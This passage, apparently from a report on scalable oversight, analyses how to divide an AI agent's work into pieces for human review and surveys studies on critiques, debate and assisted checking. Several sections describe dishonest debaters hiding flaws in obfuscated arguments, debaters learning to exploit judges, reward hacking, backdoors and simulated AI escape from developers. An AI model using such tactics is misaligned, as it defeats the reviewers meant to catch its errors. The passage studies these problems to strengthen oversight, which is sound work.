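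A later experiment at Ought, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), tested judging rather than programming. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, but not the whole argument or the review. An argument passed only if the judges' combined verdict on each step was favourable.

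Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When Ought added quotations, the verdicts were right 65 per cent of the time, rising to 69 per cent when it also added subclaims. Ought chose the pass mark for each version after seeing the data, so these figures are higher than they would be on new arguments. The difference between 65 and 69 per cent may also be due to chance.

The choice of pass mark strongly affected the results because judges disagreed widely about the same step. With the strict mark that produced the 69 per cent figure, only 1 of the 25 false claims passed, but 14 of the 24 true ones failed. With a more lenient mark, 9 false claims passed (a miss rate of 36 per cent) and 12 true ones still failed.

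Ought looked into those nine false claims. In eight cases, judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight cases the steps were too complicated. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", but he meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. Anyone who read the review could have worked this out, but the expert arguing against the claim could not find a short quotation that proved the characters were adults.

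Another claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that he was excited to see it spread. But he was excited about the film's artistic view of history, not its politics. Judges overlooked this error in the step from the subclaims to the claim.

Ought suggested making each step simpler and the arguments larger. That might help with complicated steps, but a judge who sees even less of a review is more likely to misunderstand a word like "kids". Some true claims failed for a similar reason, since a paragraph can make it clear that a critic likes a film even if no single sentence does.

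### How many errors get through at each size?

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these costs trade off against the reviewer's difficulty with large pieces. Suppose the agent makes 0.1 serious errors per hour of work, or 4 over the 40-hour reproduction. The reviewer misses 5 per cent of the errors in a piece, plus another 5 percentage points for each hour of work in it. Each join between two pieces adds 0.05 errors on average, and nobody looks for these. Review takes 15 minutes per piece, plus 6 minutes for each hour of work.

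| Hours per piece | Pieces | Miss rate (%) | Errors missed inside pieces | Errors at joins | Total undetected errors | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.95 | 2.35 | 14 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 30 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 1.55 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 45 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 5.25 |

With one-hour pieces, the reviewer catches nine in ten of the errors inside the pieces, but the 39 joins between them add almost two more errors that she never looks for. One-hour pieces leave more undetected errors than eight-hour pieces and take almost three times as long to review.

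To find the best size, let T be the length of the job, λ the number of errors per hour, a the fixed part of the miss rate, b its growth per hour of piece size, and j the number of errors per join. A job cut into pieces of s hours has T/s − 1 joins, so the number of undetected errors is:

U(s) = λT(a + bs) + j(T/s − 1)

Making the pieces slightly larger adds missed errors at a rate of λTb per hour of piece size, and removes errors at joins at a rate of jT/s². The total is lowest when these are equal:

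s = √(j / λb) = √(0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05)) = √10 ≈ 3.2 hours

The best size doesn't depend on the length of the job, so it would be the same for a 400-hour job. It also doesn't depend on the fixed part of the miss rate, because the reviewer misses that share of errors however she cuts the work. If the agent made a quarter as many errors per hour, the best size would double to 6.3 hours, because the joins would then cause a larger share of the errors.

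When a reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, even the best piece size, about 3.2 hours, leaves 1.4 undetected errors on average. If errors occur independently, the chance that the finished reproduction has none is only about one in four.

The number of undetected errors changes little around the best size. Two-hour and five-hour pieces both leave 1.55, but the five-hour pieces take three hours less to review. A manager who isn't sure of the numbers should therefore lean towards larger pieces. If each undetected error costs c hours to put right later, and r is the quarter of an hour of review time per piece, the size with the lowest total cost is:

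s = √((cj + r) / (cλb))

If an undetected error costs ten hours, this gives 3.9 hours. If it costs only one hour, it gives 7.7.

Handing over the largest piece that the reviewer can judge reliably gives a different answer, because this rule limits the miss rate on each piece but does not account for the joins between pieces. If the limit is 10 per cent, the largest allowed piece is one hour, the worst size in the table. The reviewer stays within the limit on every piece, yet 39 per cent of all the errors in the job get through. In this example, the rule gives the best size only if the limit is about 21 per cent.

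Small pieces become more useful if the group also has a good test of the combined work. Suppose it runs the whole pipeline on a small dataset with known answers, and this catches three in five of the errors at joins. The best piece size then falls to two hours, and the number of undetected errors falls from 1.4 to just under 1.

The model depends most on b, the rate at which reviewers get worse as pieces get larger, and nobody has measured this well. In the experiment with 28 developers and students, those who reviewed several small changes found no more defects than those who reviewed one large change. If b were zero, leaving the task whole would minimize undetected errors.

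Cutting the work into pieces would still have a benefit that the model leaves out, which is that reviewers can catch an error before the agent builds on it. For example, a reviewer who finds a leak in the data script on the first day saves the agent from training on leaked data. The model also uses the same error rate for pieces of any length, although agents tend to do worse on longer tasks. It also leaves out the time people lose to false alarms and to work they reject.

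The model may underestimate the errors that come with small pieces, because it counts only joins between neighbouring pieces. A choice in the data script can also conflict with the scoring script, several pieces later. Ten pieces have 9 joins between neighbours but 45 possible pairs, and forty pieces have 39 joins but 780 pairs. If even a small share of distant pairs can conflict, errors increase much faster with the number of pieces than the table shows.

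### One check at the end of a chain

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of a similar choice. It treats a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or let an AI do it and check the result. The AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, and the person then checks only the result of the last step.

A chain works only if every step in it does, and the AI repeats the chain until it succeeds. If step i succeeds with probability qᵢ, and each attempt takes t of the person's time for prompting and checking, the expected cost of a chain of n steps is:

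t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

In one of the paper's examples, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand. Prompting the AI and checking its work takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units per attempt, and the AI succeeds 95, 30 and 90 per cent of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives only the last one to the AI, and the whole job takes 35.4 units on average. If the AI instead does all three steps in a row and a person checks only the final result, it succeeds about one time in four. But each attempt takes only 4 units, the time needed to prompt and check the last step, so the job takes 15.6 units on average. Giving the AI the middle step saves time, even though it usually gets that step wrong, because the person no longer has to stop and check partway through.

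This saving depends on how hard it is to check the end of a chain. In the example, checking the first step alone takes 25 units, but checking all three together takes 4. That makes sense if a mistake in the first step is obvious in the final result, as when a program fails to run, but less so for the reproduction, where leaked test data makes the final score look better. Demirer and colleagues point out that checking could take longer as the chain grows. They argue that chaining would still save time as long as each added step takes less time to check in the chain than it would on its own.

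The model also assumes that the person recognises every failed attempt, so her miss rate is zero and the AI's reliability limits the length of a chain. The analysis suggests that one can get close to the lowest cost simply by adding steps while the chance of success stays high enough, then checking and starting a new chain.

Their approach can be applied to the reproduction. If the work has an average of 0.1 serious errors per hour, a piece that takes s hours has none with probability e^(−0.1s). If every check takes the same time, ten-hour pieces need the least checking in total. If a check instead takes a quarter of an hour plus 0.1 hours per hour of work, as in the trade-off model, the size that needs the least checking is 3.9 hours, because the reviewer has to reread a long piece in full each time it fails. This is close to the 3.2 hours that leaves the fewest undetected errors, but only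 because of the numbers chosen. The two calculations minimize different things, checking time and undetected errors, and neither includes everything a manager would care about.

Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in data on how people use AI. They found that steps done by AI tend to come one after another, and that AI is more likely to do a given step when it also does the neighbouring ones. The people who do the work recorded the order of the steps in one of the two datasets, and a language model inferred it in the other.

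Both findings fit the theory, but they can't show that one check at the end is enough. The researchers grouped steps that AI did alone with steps where it assisted a person, so the data don't show where people checked the work. They also don't show how often the results were wrong.

The model is more directly useful for deciding where to divide a task. The effort of passing work from one person to another depends on where the handoff happens. The economists use the term "natural seams" for points where there is a self-contained result, such as a finished design, that someone can describe briefly and pass on. At other points, whoever takes over has to reconstruct everything the previous worker had in mind.

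In the reproduction, a natural stopping point is when the dataset is clean and has a written description of its format, rather than partway through the cleaning. The trade-off model assigns 0.05 errors to every join, but a join at a natural stopping point probably causes fewer. A two-hour piece that ends at such a point may therefore be better than a four-hour piece that ends partway through a step. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), which discusses the same economic model, treats how to group the steps as the key design decision.

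### When every step looks right

An argument's conclusion can be wrong even if someone checks every step. Researchers ran into this problem with AI debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges between them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One system writes the change, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The two systems narrow the dispute until it depends on which version of a library is installed. A person can look that up quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

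This works only if the critic can find the faulty part. A dishonest system can split an easy question into subclaims so hard to check that the critic can't tell which one is false, even if both systems know that one of them must be. Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it had come up unplanned in experiments.

Suppose an argument depends on 20 steps, and each looks 95 per cent likely to be true. A reviewer who judges one step at a time would probably accept them all. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The argument is probably wrong, but the reviewer can't point to a step that is wrong.

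The standard example of this objection is a claim that some large number is prime. To refute it in a debate, the critic has to produce a divisor, which may be far too hard to find. Leike argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that recursive reward modelling can handle this case, because people can learn how statistical tests of primality work and accept their results as sufficient evidence. People discard the model's work if it rests only on a hunch.

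He conceded that this would not always be good enough. An AI might be excellent at predicting biological processes but unable to explain its predictions. If it designed a drug, people could not tell whether the drug was safe without trying it on patients, and even then they would miss side effects that take a very long time to appear. Recursive reward modelling would work poorly here, because evaluating the drug is no easier than designing it. He thought the greatest obstacles to alignment would probably lie elsewhere.

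It is easier to discard a hunch for lack of evidence than to discard an obfuscated argument. With a hunch, an assistant can point to where evidence is missing. In the 20-step argument, every step has some evidence, and the reviewer has to reject the whole argument because the combined evidence is too weak.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which a critic can win without finding the false step in an argument. One system, the prover, splits the question into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks a probability it claims is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither system can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, the estimator can win by giving the subclaims low probabilities, because the prover can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is too low.

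Some correct arguments also fail under these rules. If each of the 20 steps is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, the conclusion is 98 per cent likely. But if the estimator puts each step at 95 per cent, the estimate for the conclusion drops to 36 per cent. The method therefore requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the probability of the conclusion much. Code with many overlapping tests can meet this condition, because doubt about any one test makes little difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the condition is reasonable when people's judgements are imprecise anyway.

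Their result is a mathematical proof under assumptions about how problems split, not an experiment with human judges. Their first version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of them found and corrected. An earlier method avoided obfuscation by requiring the first system to write out its whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a code change, that would mean explaining how and why every part works, which loses much of the benefit of having the judge look at only one part.

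### Ten papers that share an assumption

The combined result can also be wrong even when each piece is sound. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of an AI agent that writes ten research papers, each providing evidence that the next generation of agents is not scheming. Ten independent papers would make scheming look very unlikely, but these may all rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and an error in that theory would undermine all ten.

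Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose people initially see a 50 per cent chance that the next agent is scheming, and each paper's result is three times as likely if it is not scheming as if it is. Ten independent papers reduce the probability of scheming to 1 in 59,050. Now suppose that, even after reading the papers, people see a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence about scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 5 per cent, almost 3,000 times higher, even if nobody finds a mistake in any of the papers.

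Papers can be related in this way because copies of the same model wrote them, because their reviewers share a bias, or because they use the same methods. Some of these links, such as a shared technique, are easy to see, but others are hard to find even by comparing papers two at a time. For example, if you toss two coins and record each result and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. The links can also change. If the next agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

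The reproduction could fail in the same way. Suppose the agent misreads the published paper and believes that the original researchers removed blurred images from the test set. It writes this into the plan for all ten pieces. The data script removes the images, the scoring script is written for the smaller test set, and the final report describes that set correctly. The pieces all match the plan and each other, so a reviewer who checks each one against the plan approves them all. Someone has to check the published paper to catch the mistake. Making the pieces smaller would not make this error easier to notice, contrary to what the trade-off model assumes.

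In most methods that split a task, the answers are easy to combine. A debate, for instance, breaks a claim into deductive steps, so if every step is true, the conclusion is too. But in a safety assessment, each piece of evidence gives only a probability, and whoever combines them has to know how the pieces are related. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests borrowing from engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), some of whom map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

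Using fewer pieces also leaves people with fewer results to combine. At one extreme, a single experiment would settle whether the next agent is scheming, and there would be nothing to combine. At the other, people would have to weigh every paper together. They could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, but then they would have to trust its choice.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests testing a different approach, in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new results for people to check. A separate agent would see only those results and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the results would score. The score would measure how much of the original research the results capture, but if the original conclusions were wrong, high-scoring results would reproduce them.

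The paper still accepts that splitting is useful if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. That condition is necessary but may not be enough. In the trade-off model, one-hour pieces are the easiest to judge, but they leave the most errors in the finished job.

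## How much more can people check with AI help?

Cutting a job into small pieces causes errors where the pieces meet, so it may be better to help the reviewer judge larger pieces. Researchers have tried AI assistance in the form of lists of possible flaws, programs rearranged so that people can follow them, debates between two models, and suggested answers, among others. Most of these improved people's verdicts in at least some experiments. The gains tended to be largest when people could quickly confirm what the assistant told them.

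### Critiques of summaries

A critique points out a possible flaw, and the person decides whether it is real. You have to read the original to notice that a summary leaves something out, but you may only have to look at one passage to confirm it.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested at OpenAI whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Each participant got a text of about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and a short summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting. They then listed as many flaws in the summary as they could. Half the time, they also saw eight critiques by a model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was part of a video game.

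With this help, people listed about 50 per cent more flaws in roughly the same time. They found flaws in 54 per cent of model-written summaries when working alone and in 78 per cent with help.

To check whether people were simply accepting bad critiques, the team had some labellers write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent of the time with help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73 per cent of the unaided complaints and 71 per cent of the assisted ones to be valid, so the help did not noticeably lower the quality of the complaints.

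A miss rate of 55 per cent is still very high for a text that people can read in a quarter of an hour, though the instruction to read only as much as they needed may explain part of it. Saunders and colleagues also warned that their task was not really hard to evaluate and that the gains might not extend to harder work. Evaluation took people up to about ten minutes, so help could not save much time.

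### Flaws that a model detects but can't explain

Critiques help only if the assistant can put a flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well models generate answers, detect poor ones and explain what is wrong with them. To put these abilities on one scale, they had a model write two answers to each question and kept one. They chose it in three ways:

- At random, which measures how well the model generates answers.
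- By the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, which measures detection.
- By critiques. The model criticised both answers, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and the team kept the answer with the less serious one.

One measure was how often people preferred the kept answer to an ordinary answer from the same model. Choosing the kept answer at random scores 50 per cent. The best possible score when choosing among N answers is 1 − 1/(2N), which is 75 per cent for two answers.

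Detection and critiques both did better than random choice, except on tasks the models could not do at all. For summaries, detection did better than critiques, and the gap was about the same for the largest and smallest models. The researchers took this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques.

The gap depends on the task, with critiques doing worse than detection on logical formulas but better on addition and reading comprehension. The comparison is also biased in both directions. It favours critiques because a model can raise a complaint that may be wrong and let the person decide. In summaries, a model may detect poor work from the style of a labeller whose work tends to be poor, which helps detection without revealing any particular flaw.

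In the reproduction of the machine-learning experiment, an assistant might correctly rate the data script as probably faulty without locating the leak. The reviewer would then have a reason to search harder, but no specific fault to confirm.

### Real bugs and invented ones

Two years later, another OpenAI team tested critiques of code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. To keep the bugs hard to find, they checked that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used RLHF on those rankings to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4.

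Contractors also reviewed code without help, and they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. The team thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and then because they were unfamiliar with particular libraries and the bugs were difficult.

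CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. To control this balance, the team generated 28 critiques of each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + w × number of passages criticised

A larger w favours longer critiques. The team did not know which value would be best for training.

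Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced much more complete reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a post about the same work, adds that other contractors preferred the joint reviews to unaided ones more than 60 per cent of the time. The paper and the post differ on what another figure, 63 per cent, measures. In the paper's abstract, it is how often people preferred model-written critiques of naturally occurring bugs to human ones, but in the post it is how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

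The team also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave only 6 per cent of the "flawless" answers such a low rating. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

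These results all concern short answers. McAleese and colleagues did not test code spread over several files or bugs spread over many lines. They also assumed that catching more bugs would make the trained model better, because testing this would have been too expensive. OpenAI acknowledged that if a task is extremely complex, even an expert with a model's help may not be able to evaluate the result.

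In June 2024, OpenAI was starting to build similar critics into its labelling process. AI reviewers have since become common in open-source projects, where they are often the only recorded reviewers of an agent's pull request. But pull request records don't show how many bugs the AI reviewers miss, or whether people read code less carefully after an AI has commented on it.

### Rearranging a program for its reader

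Decomposition can help a reviewer even when she judges the whole job at once. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a complete program and then rearrange it into small functions, each with a description of its purpose. They rejected any version whose outputs differed from the original's on the test cases. The programmer reviewing it still saw the entire program, rather than receiving the parts separately.

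Some ways of splitting a program are more helpful than others. The team measured this by how quickly people could repair the result. If q(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after t minutes of repair, and T is the time allowed, the "assistive value" of a version is

∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

Suppose a program passes no tests until someone finds the bug, and then passes 80 per cent of them. If they find it 10 minutes into a one-hour session, the value is 0.8 times the remaining 50 minutes, or 40. If they take 40 minutes, the value is 0.8 × 20 = 16.

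The team collected pairs of better and worse versions, along with people's comments on what had helped. GPT-4 used five of these pairs as examples when it criticised, revised and ranked new versions. In 78.1 per cent of cases, it correctly predicted which of two versions people would repair more effectively. People who compared the versions without repairing them were right 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. This is a reason to test assistance by people's results as well as by whether they like it.

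The main experiment used 30 competition problems for which GPT-4's program failed at least one test. The participants were 11 experts, some of them medallists in programming olympiads, and 19 less experienced programmers. The less experienced group fully repaired 30 per cent of the programs in their original form and 63 per cent in the rearranged form. For the experts, the figures were 57 and 90 per cent. With the rearranged programs, the less experienced group took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average of 68 per cent of tests passed, and the experts were 2.4 times faster.

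Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems, which the researchers defined as those that took the less experienced group more than 40 minutes to repair. There was little benefit on problems that took less than 25 minutes. Sorting problems this way may exaggerate the difference. An ordinary problem can be classed as hard because somebody had a slow day, and the next attempt will then look faster with or without help.

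The experiment by Wen and colleagues does not measure how often people miss faults, because every program was faulty and the participants' job was to debug it. A reviewer who has to decide whether code is sound does not know in advance that it has a fault. The experiment also did not test the kind of subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

### Debate with and without hidden evidence

Researchers often compare AI debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge asks it questions.

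*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

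Debate helps less reliably when there is no hidden text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes debate's advantage over consultancy as smaller in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic. An honest debater can quote the sentence that settles the matter when the answer is in a text, but a long calculation may have no such sentence.

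Debate could help the reviewer check the agent's reproduction of a published result, depending on what the debaters disagree about. She can open the agent's codebase but may not have time to read it, so a debater who quotes the line that puts test images into the training data saves her from having to find it. If the debaters instead disagree about whether a small difference from the published score matters, neither can quote a line that settles the question.

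Two later studies tested whether debate can correct people who start with the wrong belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Their accuracy on factual claims rose by 6.9 points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

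The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy may be no better than guessing, which would score 50 per cent. The percentages are consistent with 92 people giving 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after it. If that was the sample, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the final accuracy is 47 to 67 per cent. These judges also started about ten percentage points below those in the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve.

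The team also asked some people about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. The researchers describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is not evidence that it did. Combining several people's answers by a weighted vote gave the best result for human judges, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

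Debate was less dependable for AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, which could be due to chance. According to the same review, Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training on debates reduced reward hacking. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that it improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge.

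### When the AI is already more accurate than the reviewer

People who are less accurate than an AI can still improve its results if they make different mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people with no special expertise. The questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and majority votes among people were right 49.9 per cent.

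The researchers first tried sending questions to people when the AI was unsure or the people were more confident. The best rule reached 69.3 per cent accuracy, or about four more correct answers in 952. They estimated that the study had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

Routing could gain little because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Even perfect routing would have reached only about 78 per cent accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, and on deception it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The routing rules used the AI's answer for 93 to 99 per cent of the questions. An earlier study by Jain and colleagues (2025), which covered only factual claims, found a larger gain, from 87.7 per cent for the AI alone to 89.3 per cent for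 the combination. People's own accuracy in that study was 80.6 per cent.

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on questions where the AI had low confidence. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the AI split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. People then answered the subtasks where the AI had low confidence (about a fifth), and the AI combined the results. The table gives the number of correct majority-vote answers on the 122 test questions, calculated from the paper's percentages.

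| Type of question | Questions | People alone | People with two suggestions | Subtasks shared with people | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need a web search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Expert academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
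| Deception | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

With two suggestions, people's votes were right on one more question than the AI. Individual accuracy rose more, from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, while the AI scored 37.7 per cent. But most of this gain came from people adopting correct answers. The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but only by 5.3 points, a rise that could be chance, where it was wrong. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

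Sharing subtasks produced fewer correct answers than people got alone. The paper reports a gain of 25 points on QuALITY, but people received only 0.5 per cent of the subtasks and the combined score equals the AI's score alone, so people's answers contributed little to the gain. The factual questions are better evidence that sharing can help. People received almost half of those subtasks, and the combination got 11 of 20 questions right, more than either people or the AI alone, although with so few questions this could easily be luck.

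Sharing got all 17 deception questions wrong. (The paper's introduction describes this as a gain of zero points, but its detailed results show an accuracy of zero.) The question was whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model instead split up the content of the conversation, such as advice about gardening, so nobody received that question as a subtask. An assistant could make the same mistake in the reproduction by splitting "Is this result sound?" into whether each script runs and whether its output has the right format. The reviewer could then answer every part correctly without anyone checking for leaked data.

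### What over-reliance can cost

The suggestions in Xu and colleagues' experiment helped least in the cases where people overseeing AI most need help. Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of the earlier chat-assistant experiment had suggested the same problem.

Help can even raise the miss rate if the reviewer stops looking for herself. Let a be the share of errors that the assistant reports, c the share of correct reports that she accepts, and u the share of the remaining errors that she misses in her own search. Her miss rate is then

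m = (1 − ac)u

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer would miss 30 per cent of errors on her own. An AI assistant reports 60 per cent of the errors, and she accepts nine in ten of those reports, which leaves 46 per cent of the errors uncaught. If she keeps searching as carefully as before, and the remaining errors are no harder for her to find than the others, she misses 30 per cent of them, and her overall miss rate falls to about 14 per cent. If she only checks the assistant's reports, she misses all the remaining errors, and her miss rate rises to 46 per cent.

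The help reduces her miss rate only if u stays below 0.30/0.46, or about 65 per cent. She therefore has to find more than a third of the errors that the assistant did not report. That may be hard if she and the assistant tend to overlook the same things, or if invented bugs have used up her time. As a precaution, she could write down her own findings before she opens the assistant's report. She would give up some of the time saved, but u would stay close to what it was without help.

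### How far can help be stacked?

The assistant's work also needs checking, and recursive reward modelling uses further assistants to check it. McAleese and colleagues described CriticGPT as only the first step of that process and said they did not know when a second step would be appropriate.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied longer chains, with AI models in place of people. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and a usually stronger opponent that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If the guard's score in the game is G and the opponent's is H, the guard wins with probability

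1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player who is 400 points ahead wins about ten times in eleven. The researchers also gave each model a score for general ability. They assume that a model's skill in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with its general score, then levels off.

In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose skill in the game rises point for point with general ability, the total gap to cover is D points, and a guard has an advantage of A points over an opponent of the same general ability. With n equal steps, the whole chain succeeds with probability

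[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

The table applies this formula to some invented cases.

| Total gap (D) | Guard's advantage (A) | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 400 | 9% | 25% | 33% |

If the guard and its opponent are evenly matched at equal ability, extra steps only add chances to fail. If the guard has the advantage, a few intermediate steps help, but too many lower the chance of success again. Adding steps does not create this advantage, so it is important to find forms of oversight in which checking is easier than deceiving.

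Engels and colleagues estimated the advantage from four games between language models. For a general gap of 400 points, they calculated success rates of:

- 51.7 per cent for debate;
- 13.5 per cent for Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer;
- 10.0 per cent for finding a backdoor in a program;
- 9.4 per cent for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from its developer.

The rates fell further against stronger opponents. Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time in a single debate.

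These figures don't carry over directly to a person reviewing an agent's work. In the backdoor game, for example, more capable opponents won more often because their altered programs were more likely to pass the original tests. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the guard than those from weaker models. The researchers noted that the backdoors were often obvious to people and simpler than real attacks, which can span several files.

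### Has help been shown to allow larger pieces?

None of these experiments measured how large a piece people could judge reliably with help and without it. They measured how much better or faster people worked with help on pieces of roughly fixed size, such as one summary, a short block of code or a single claim. Wen and colleagues came closest by comparing easy and hard problems, but they sorted the problems by repair time and did not set a tolerable miss rate.

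If AI help makes a reviewer's verdicts more accurate at one task size, we can't calculate a larger evaluation limit from that result alone. Suppose, as in the earlier trade-off model, that an unaided reviewer misses 5 per cent of errors plus 5 percentage points for each hour of work in the piece. If the highest acceptable miss rate is 25 per cent, her evaluation limit is four hours. Now suppose that an AI assistant lowers her miss rate from 15 to 10 per cent in an experiment with two-hour pieces.

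If the assistant removes a third of her misses at every size, her limit rises to six and a half hours. If it lowers her miss rate by five percentage points at every size, her limit rises to five hours. If it helps with short pieces but no longer helps once they reach four hours, her limit stays the same. To tell these cases apart, a group would have to measure her miss rate at several lengths, with and without the assistant.

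## Does the limit rise or fall as models improve?

A miss rate measured with this year's model may not hold for next year's. With a better model, the agent makes fewer serious errors, but those that remain may be harder to see. The assistant that helps the reviewer check the work also improves, since developers can build it from the same model as the agent.

The trade-off model for the 40-hour reproduction gives a feel for how these effects compare. It put the best piece size at

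s = √(j / λb)

where λ is the number of serious errors the agent makes per hour of work, b is how much the reviewer's miss rate grows with each extra hour in a piece, and j is the number of errors at each join between pieces. If the agent makes half as many errors, the best size grows by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. If the miss rate also grows twice as fast, λb is the same as before and the gain disappears.

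The table starts from the same invented numbers as before. The evaluation limit is for a reviewer who may miss at most 25 per cent of the errors in a piece. The last column assumes the group uses the best size.

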